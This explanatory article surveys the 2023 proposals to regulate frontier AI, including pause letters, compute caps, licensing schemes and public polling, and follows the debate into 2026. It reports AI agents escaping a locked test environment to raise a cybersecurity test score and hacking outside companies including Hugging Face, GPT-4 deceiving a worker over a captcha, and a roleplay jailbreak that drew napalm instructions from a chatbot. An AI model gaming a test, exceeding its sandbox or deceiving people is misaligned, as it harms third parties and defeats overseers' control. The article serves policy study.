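# The 2023 proposals for regulating frontier AI and the arguments over them

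## What was asked for in 2023 and why

Frontier AI regulation means rules aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, however they are used. In 2023 researchers, company heads, campaigners and legislators proposed many such rules. Some wanted companies to make public promises, while others wanted government permits or a halt to the training of stronger models. They all worried about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI systems.

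Two OpenAI products brought frontier AI into politics. ChatGPT, a chatbot launched in November 2022, had 100 million users in under two months, according to Anderljung and Korinek's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023. Earlier AI systems had mostly handled one kind of material, such as images or speech. A single new model could write code, summarise documents and answer questions on almost anything, and the public could try it at home. Much of the progress had come from increased computing power. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites an estimate that the computation used for notable AI systems had been growing 4.2-fold a year. People alarmed by GPT-4 therefore had reason to expect stronger models soon.

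Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The two thresholds that recur in the debate are 10^26 operations, from an American executive order of October 2023, and 10^25, from the European Union's AI Act. No developer had used as many as 10^26 operations to train a model at the time, and doing so would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone.

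A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is at or near the highest capability of its time and could have abilities dangerous to the public. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined it by possible danger because they wanted duties to begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Their examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control by deception. In July 2023 they saw no such ability in any model then in use, but thought the next generation might have one. They conceded that their definition was too loose to write into law.

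A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through a website or a paid connection, so the developer can still change the model or switch it off.

### The year in order

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It had the most eminent signatories of any of the year's documents but proposed no specific measures. More than 350 people who work on AI signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement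 Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders had not signed.

The sentence mentions no law, agency or deadline, so people who disagreed about every actual measure could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but no evidence for licensing, a pause or anything else on the list below. Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wanted Congress to start with existential risk, but in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* he still complained of "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk".

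Others proposed concrete measures, beginning with campaigners. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) has gathered 31,810 signatures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then raised licensing before a Senate subcommittee, in testimony reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). In July, seven companies made promises to the White House, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). In September, two senators from opposing parties published a licensing plan, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). By the end of the year, the American president, an international summit and the EU's negotiators had also acted, as Anderljung and Korinek recount.

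| Date in 2023 | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Pause letter | The Future of Life Institute asks laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 16 May | Senate hearing | Altman suggests licensing or registration above a threshold of capability |
| 30 May | Statement on extinction | The Center for AI Safety ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war |
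| 21 July | White House commitments | Seven companies promise security testing and public reports on their systems |
| 8 September | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Two senators propose licences from an independent oversight body |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden requires reports on models above 10^26 operations |
| November | Bletchley summit | 28 governments, including the American and the Chinese, sign a declaration on the risks |
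| December | EU AI Act deal | Negotiators agree on a special category for models that pose "systemic risk" |

### The reasoning behind the proposals

Most of these proposals draw on one argument, which Anderljung and colleagues set out at length. The 24 of them came from universities and think tanks, but also from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, firms that the rules would bind. The paper lists regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve their own interests, among the ways its plan could go wrong. Its argument starts from three difficulties.

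Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly, and nobody can test for every skill a general-purpose model might have. For example, researchers had wide access to GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, for nine months before anyone discovered that asking it to think step by step made it much better at solving problems. The model already had this ability at launch, but a test then would have missed it.

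Some researchers dispute the claim about abrupt jumps, calling them a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring. When answers are scored by how close they come to being correct, the improvement often looks gradual. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, since a car either crashes or does not, and that nobody knows in advance which gentler measure would have predicted the result. The reply is fair, but the case for testing does not depend on it. GPT-3's hidden ability went unnoticed because nobody had thought to look for it, and a smoother curve would not have helped. The GPT-3 example is weaker as evidence of danger, because better problem-solving is harmless in itself. In 2023, the step from surprising abilities to surprising *dangerous* abilities was still an extrapolation.

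Misuse of a released model is also hard to prevent. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for ways round the refusals, known as jailbreaks. In April 2023 one user found that ChatGPT would explain how to produce napalm if asked to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. A month later Altman testified that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for disallowed content. But a refusal rate averaged over a company's own test requests is a poor guide to how a model will handle a determined user, who will try a hundred phrasings and needs only one to work. Developers also cannot simply remove the harmful abilities and keep the rest, because the same skill often has both harmful and legitimate uses. Fluent copywriting helps a company with its newsletters and a propagandist with disinformation, and the developer cannot tell which of these the model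 is being used for.

Finally, capabilities spread fast. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it shared only with researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. A company cannot recall a file that strangers have copied the way it can recall a faulty product. The problem is worse because the most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one.

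Imitating an existing model was also cheap. In March 2023 a Stanford group spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to behave like ChatGPT. Later research found that such copies fall short of the models they imitate, which suggests that $600 does not buy the capabilities of a frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues still call open release an important public good for most models, and ask for restraint only at the frontier.

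The three difficulties compound. A developer may not know what its model can do, cannot reliably block its harmful capabilities, and cannot get the model back once the weights are out. If this is right, a regulator who watches only hospitals, police forces and power stations will miss the criminal who downloads the weights, and it is better to act before release, or even before training. The proposals therefore repeatedly include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified harmful thing, along with checks by outsiders and release decisions that depend on the results.

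Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the dangerous abilities will arrive and that building a frontier model will continue to require resources only a handful of companies have. If millions of people become able to build one, they write, regulators might do better to police how models are used and strengthen society's defences.

### What the polls found

Campaigners believed the public supported them. The Center for AI Safety cited a mid-May Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults, 61% of whom saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. The Hill covered the poll in *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023).

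The largest poll on the pause is also the most slanted. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but named no opponent of the idea. It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% were in favour and 13% against.

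Polls that corrected the earlier poll's slant still found majority support for a pause. In a second poll, YouGov split people into three groups. Support was 58% among those who saw only the question, 61% among those who first read about the technology leaders' letter, as in the earlier poll, and 60% among those who read about the letter and a short case against a pause. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) told 2,444 adults that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and estimated 51% support and 25% opposition.

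Poll results on the pace of AI are much less reliable. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and only 8% wanted to speed it up. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters in July for the institute, which openly campaigns for regulation. The announcement seems to have mistakenly combined figures from two questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 polls, lists one question with a split of 72% to 12% and another, asked after brief arguments, with a split of 82% to 8%.

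Whether most people wanted AI development to slow down depends on what other answers the pollster offered them. When the polling firm Public First let people say that development should continue at about the same pace, 39% did so, while 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in another survey from the same year, 49% thought development was too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine. Few people in any of these polls wanted development to go faster.

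Majorities in three polls supported a new federal AI regulator, though the margins varied widely. Rethink Priorities asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and found 70% in favour and 21% against. Monmouth University had asked a nearly identical question in January and found 55% in favour and 41% against. In the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's poll, 56% supported a federal agency, 14% opposed one and 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

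The firmest finding is that people became more concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023) asked 11,201 adults in the summer how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and 52% said they were more concerned than excited. Eight months earlier, 38% had given that answer to the same question, so a change in wording cannot explain the rise.

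Many people shared this concern, but few felt it strongly. In one survey, 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) found that the most common reason among the 26% who disagreed was that other problems mattered more. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, 72% worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, and 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In the polls from that year that AI Impacts reviewed, fewer than 1% of people called AI the country's most important problem, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1% in one survey and 15% in another.

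A legislator could conclude from the polls that cautious rules would meet little public hostility, and perhaps that they would win few votes. The polls are a poor guide to which rules people wanted, because most respondents had never had to weigh a licence against a reporting duty. Rethink Priorities itself worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked.

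### The options, and where their supporters part

Many people backed several measures at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), for example, asked for treaties, licences, audits before training, limits on open release and a pause. The measures differ greatly in how much power they would give government. The table orders them from least power to most, with international agreements last because they can extend any of the others across borders.

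| Option | What government could do | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Ask companies for promises and publicise them | The White House commitments |
| Liability | Let courts award damages after harm has occurred | One of the demands in the pause letter |
| Rules for uses | Regulate AI in areas such as credit or policing, and leave the models alone | IBM's testimony at the May hearing |
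| Baseline rules | Impose binding duties, such as risk assessment, reporting and audits, without requiring prior permission | Executive Order 14110 (mainly reporting); the EU deal |
| Licensing | Refuse a developer permission to train or release a model | Altman's testimony; the Blumenthal-Hawley framework |
| Pause or cap | Forbid all developers to train models beyond a set level | The pause letter, if companies would not stop by themselves |
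| International agreements | Anything from a joint declaration to a treaty with an inspectorate | The Bletchley Declaration; the Future of Life Institute's call for treaties |

Supporters of these options disagree on three questions. The first is whether regulators can tell which models are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that no rigorous method could settle this before training, and a licensing office that cannot tell will either approve dangerous models or delay harmless ones. The second is whether rules can hold when developers elsewhere build or release similar models. If they can't, a strict country bears the burden of its rules and gains little safety. The third is whether reporting duties are enough or government must be able to stop a model. Anderljung and Korinek imagined the Commerce Department learning, through the new executive order, that a company was about to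 release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They were unsure what, if anything, the government could then do.

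## Pausing or capping the training of more powerful models

A pause would stop developers before anyone has found a particular model to be dangerous. Supporters argue that this is right because nobody can yet show that a model much stronger than today's would be safe. They compare this to nuclear power, where a company that could not show that a new reactor was safe would not be allowed to build it.

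The rest of the case concerns competition. A laboratory that pauses alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals, who train the stronger model anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers in its title to the textbook situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by continuing. Supporters therefore want all developers to stop together. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) speculates that the laboratories themselves would like a pause and continue only because they fear each other. Three years later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies endorsed much the same account.

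### From six months to an indefinite halt

The Future of Life Institute made the mildest demand. In its pause letter, which its staff wrote in consultation with outside experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, it called on AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling existing products, and most AI research could continue. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

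"More powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning. When asked, the Future of Life Institute suggested pausing training runs that used more than some threshold of compute, but it did not propose a number. It also did not name anyone to check that companies had stopped. The fallback, a government moratorium, was weaker still because it would probably have required new laws, which legislatures seldom pass within six months.

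Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had been warning about AI for some two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little and did not sign it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which *Time* published on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that engineers normally learn from their failures, but that if a machine much smarter than people goes wrong, everyone will die and no one can learn from the mistake. The first critical attempt therefore has to succeed, and he saw no plan for ensuring that it would. On this view, a fixed date for lifting the halt would make no sense.

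He proposed that governments shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

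This follows from his premise that building the machine would kill everyone, because even a terrible war would then be the lesser evil. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at a few per cent, and who expects wars between nuclear powers to escalate, can take the danger from AI seriously and still reject the airstrikes.

### A compute cap and a single consortium

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Miotti and Wasil's paper *Taking control* proposed a lasting limit on training, built around a new international body called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task.) The plan has two compute thresholds. Only MAGIC could train models above the upper one, a cap that would initially be 10^24 operations. Between the cap and a lower "danger threshold", for which the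 paper gives no number, a company would need approval from a regulator certified by MAGIC. Below the danger threshold nothing would change, and Miotti and Wasil expected most AI development to fall there.

The cap was strict enough that it would probably have outlawed training another GPT-4, as well as anything stronger. The proposal set it at 10^24 operations, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. That was a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's executive order soon required reports. MAGIC would also have to revise the cap over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

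Enforcement would begin in one country, preferably the United States or Britain. Its government would prohibit training above the cap, keep a register of large training runs and maintain a direct line to the companies behind them. It would also build what Miotti and Wasil call a kill switch, which is mostly a procedure for officials to order the developer or the owner of the data centre to stop a run or withdraw a model. Officials would rehearse this every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

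The first country would then draft a treaty. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year of the summit. Members would deny advanced chips to states that stayed out and could impose sanctions on them. To meet this timetable, governments that had not yet agreed on a joint declaration would have had to give up their companies' most valuable research.

Miotti and Wasil wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. Training would wait until the developer had convinced a regulator that the danger was acceptably low. Under the safety policies that some developers were then writing for themselves, training continues until testers find a danger. Miotti and Wasil cited as a model the American nuclear regulator's safety goal, which limits the cancer risk a reactor may add for people living nearby to 0.1%. An AI developer might have to show that its model could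 not deceive people of its own accord, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

They admitted that these were only illustrations and that experts do not know how to prove an AI system safe. Until somebody worked out what adequate proof would be, a regulator who applied the standard honestly would have to refuse everyone who sought approval for a model between the thresholds, so the licensing system would in practice be a ban.

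The cap would still allow MAGIC to build stronger AI once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. This arrangement would end the race between companies, but it would also give one institution a monopoly on what its founders consider the most dangerous technology in the world. The paper says little about who would restrain that institution, beyond an appeal to democratic oversight.

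### The objections

Some critics complained that the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing. Others shared the letter's concern about future models but thought a pause would fail or make matters worse.

Some people doubted that anyone could verify a pause, since training takes place inside private data centres. Supporters reply that frontier training is too big to hide. Miotti and Wasil point out that only a few data centres are large enough for it and that the chips differ substantially from those in consumer products, so inspectors could watch the big sites and leave ordinary users alone. This was a good answer for the largest training runs of 2023, but it is a worse one for a cap that must keep falling as methods improve, because every reduction adds to the number of data centres that inspectors have to watch.

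A pause might also make later progress more abrupt. If a government forbids large training runs while chip production and research continue, developers can jump straight to a far stronger model when the ban ends, without anyone learning from the models in between. The risk grows with the length of the pause. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute estimated at the time, the compute available for a training run would roughly double during a six-month pause and grow more than a thousandfold during a five-year one. The second figure is surely too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them. The objection is still serious for a long pause with a fixed end, though slight for a six-month one. A cap that a regulator raises in small steps largely avoids the problem, provided the regulator can resist pressure to raise it all at once.

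A pause could also let careless companies reach the dangerous models first, if they carry on while careful ones wait. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first point was plausible in March 2023, but the institute also conceded that the reforms it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A six-month pause would therefore have ended before the reforms were finished, while a longer one would have given rivals time to catch up. Yudkowsky's proposal and Miotti and Wasil's avoid this problem by binding the rivals too, but neither can work without China's agreement.

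The institute defended the six-month pause by arguing that it would channel political will and let the companies start coordinating. It cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted certain experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Biotechnology flourished afterwards, which shows that researchers can stop and start again without ruining a field. But those biologists did not work for companies racing to sell the results, and competition was the reason the institute gave for needing a collective pause.

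Other critics questioned what safety researchers could accomplish during a pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, needs capable models to work on. Belrose described the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural pause, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on and produced mostly theory of little use. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers during a pause in 2023 would still have had GPT-4, a far better subject than anything available in 2019. Belrose's argument that the same experiments often improve both a model's alignment and its abilities is harder to answer, since it implies that a ban on improving abilities could also hinder alignment research.

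Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now wants to slow down, but he thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei has an interest here, since Anthropic was among the companies that would have had to stop. He also overstates a little, because OpenAI had already documented how testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a human worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. But he is probably right that six months with the models of 2026 would teach researchers much more than six months with GPT-4.

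If so, the timing of a pause matters at least as much as its length, and the letter had tied its pause to a model that was already on sale. Alaga and Schuett proposed a different trigger later in 2023, in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause the work concerned and notify the others, who would pause similar work until they had adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey was small, and the principle was easy to accept because each respondent could decide what "sufficiently" meant. The scheme also depends on the tests detecting dangerous capabilities in time.

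### How the demand came back

No general pause took place. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collected signatories' views on what should happen next.

In October 2025 the institute tried again with a shorter and more radical text. Its Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people had signed by late 2026, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement no longer asked anyone to stop at the current level of AI, and it dropped the time limit, so the complaint that six months was too short did not apply. But it named nobody to judge whether the two conditions had been met, and did not explain how to tell, during training,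 that a model was about to become superintelligent.

The next calls for a pause came from inside the companies. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Claude had by then written more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and the company warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face.

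The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, as quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

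The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording. However, only about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind signed, by a count that Mowshowitz quotes. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling". He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers who felt that way about a bridge would close it at once. Mowshowitz answers that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign. That is a good defence of the letter as a political document, though it leaves open how many of the signatories would support an actual slowdown.

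Some people outside the companies wanted more. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to pace development together. Although they had just written binding rules, they thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

On 12 September Amodei went beyond the employees' letter and called for slower progress now, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies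 in democracies then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states as far as they can verify one. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Leaders of other large AI companies backed a slowdown within days, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

In November, Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also outlines legislation. His main reason was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

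Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. A week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki had argued for industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a disputed measure of capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

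| Call | Trigger | Length | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | None needed: stop at the level of GPT-4 | At least six months | The companies, or governments if they refuse |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None needed, but only superintelligence is banned | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not named |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI research outrunning human control; only preparation for now | Not stated | Still to be designed, with American support |
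| Amodei, September 2026 | Faster progress since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack | No end date; even an extra year or two would help | Evaluators inside companies, then industry and governments |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | A model reaching an agreed limit | Until the developer shows adequate safeguards | Not named |

OpenAI paused its frontier training in 2026, and no other company joined it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused after its agents escaped that summer and had moved resources to safety. The agents escaped again in September because OpenAI's security upgrades were insufficient, and the company paused a second time, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

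These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, that no laboratory can ever pause alone. They do not show that a laboratory would pause for long, or on suspicion alone. OpenAI stopped after its own systems had broken out, when continuing would have been hard to defend. Supporters of a general pause want developers to stop before a breakout happens, but the economic cost of stopping has risen since 2023. By July 2026, Axios reported, roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a long halt would hurt millions of savers as well as the laboratories.

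## Licensing models before they are trained or released

Licensing would let AI development continue, but a developer would need the government's permission before training a frontier model, before releasing it, or both. In 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft, senators from both parties and the campaigners behind the pause letter all endorsed some version of licensing, though they disagreed on basic points, such as whether GPT-4 would have needed a licence.

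### Who would need a licence, and for what

Sam Altman made the best-known proposal twice. His written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), asked the government only to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. A government that registers a model only learns that it exists, while one that licenses it can refuse to allow it.

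Altman went further in the hearing itself, on 16 May. When a senator asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day, Altman said he would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He also proposed that models pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and that independent auditors check the results. When another senator pressed him, he said he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems to come, not for what models could do at the time.

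Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside him, wanted a stricter system. A developer would have to make a safety case, as a drug company does before the FDA, and qualified outsiders would judge it. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that the benefits outweigh the harms. "If you're going to introduce something to 100 million people," Marcus said, somebody has to look at it first. He also wanted the agency to be able to recall products.

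Nine days later Microsoft published the most detailed plan, *Governing AI*, which proposed separate licences for training a highly capable model, deploying it, and running the data centres where both take place. A developer would give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, have its own staff and outsiders test the model, and keep monitoring it after release. Data-centre operators would meet security standards and verify their customers' identity, as banks must, and might also report any customer whose computing looked like a large training run. Microsoft owns such data centres and had built the one in Iowa that OpenAI used to develop GPT-4, so under its own plan it would have held licences, supplied other licence-holders and helped enforce the rules, though it said developers could also qualify with their own facilities.

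Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee where Altman had testified. Their one-page framework of September 2023, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, covered "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have to register with an independent oversight body and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents. The framework uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably and doesn't specify when the body should refuse an applicant. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Microsoft nonetheless told Congress that the plan struck "a sensible balance".

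The Future of Life Institute wanted auditors to examine a developer's safety and security arrangements before any large training run. The developer would later need approval to deploy the model, which would require showing that the model posed no undue risk and that its benefits outweighed its harms. The institute then backed a regime like the two senators' in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice. The letter compares the new regulator to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is an odd comparison for supporters of prior approval to make, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

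Anderljung and colleagues were the most hesitant about licensing. They thought it was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, where other methods looked inadequate, and warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted. They would start by requiring a licence for wide deployment if models became dangerous enough, and perhaps add one for development.

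| Proposal | Who needs a licence | For what | From whom | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Developers above a capability threshold, probably not yet reached | Development and release | A new federal agency | The agency withdraws it |
| Microsoft | Developers of highly capable models; data-centre operators | Training, deployment, running the data centre | A new regulator | Not stated |
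| Blumenthal and Hawley | Developers of models like GPT-4, or of models for high-risk uses | Stage not stated, but testing comes before deployment | An independent oversight body | Presumably by dropping the required programmes |
| Future of Life Institute | Developers of the most powerful systems | An audit before training, approval before deployment | A national regulator | Not stated, though monitoring continues |
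| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier developers, once the risk justifies it | Wide deployment, perhaps also development | An authority they leave open | By ceasing to meet the safety standards |

### One developer's path through the system

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides developing a frontier model into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Regulators could require a licence for each. Suppose they did, with details taken from Smith, Microsoft, and Anderljung and colleagues, and that an invented company, Northgate, wanted to train a model above the threshold.

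Northgate first rents computing from a licensed data centre, whose owner has already satisfied the regulator about its locks, guards and cybersecurity. Northgate then applies for a licence to develop the model. It states how large the training run will be, how it will keep hackers and its own staff from stealing the weights, how it will record safety incidents, and which dangerous abilities it expects the model to have. Because the model doesn't exist yet, Northgate can offer evidence only about itself and its earlier models, and has to predict the rest.

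The regulator agrees, on condition that Northgate tests the model at set intervals during training. Halfway through training, the testers find that the model gives far better help with growing a dangerous virus than any previous model. Northgate has to report this, and the regulator can halt training until Northgate shows that its security and safeguards are good enough for such a model.

When training ends, Northgate applies for a licence to deploy. It can now submit real evidence, including its own test results, the findings of outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, a description of its safeguards and a plan for monitoring how customers use the model. The regulator can attach conditions to the licence. It might allow Northgate to offer the model through a website that blocks questions about viruses, but forbid it to publish the weights.

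If users discover a way round the block after release, Northgate must report it, and the regulator can suspend the licence until Northgate has fixed the problem. Suspension works because Northgate can still switch the model off. If the regulator had let Northgate publish the weights, withdrawing the licence would not have affected copies already downloaded.

A regulator could simplify the process by requiring a licence only for deployment, which is closer to how most industries work. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why that may not be enough. Someone can steal a model before its release, and a developer may use it internally or test it on a smaller group of people first. Some developers may never release their model, and sell only what it produces. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 supports their argument, since it happened during a test, when a rule about release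 would not have applied. However, a licence to develop requires the regulator to decide when it knows least about the model.

Regulators must also decide whether to license the company or the model, a choice that Anderljung and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Bank regulators license the company. They judge its managers and controls, then let it open accounts without asking each time. A drug company needs approval for each drug. Licensing the company is quicker and suits developers who update their models every few weeks, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. Licensing each model catches more dangerous models, but somebody must then decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a new one. Revoking a company's licence would also shut down its whole business rather than one product, so a regulator might hesitate to do it.

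### Drugs, test aircraft and dangerous germs

Supporters of licensing point out that governments already license other dangerous products. The most common comparison is with drugs, and it fits the release stage in one important way. Nobody can tell what a model is able to do by inspecting its weights, just as nobody can tell from a molecule's structure alone whether it will cure or poison people. Drug companies therefore have to test a drug and show the results before selling it.

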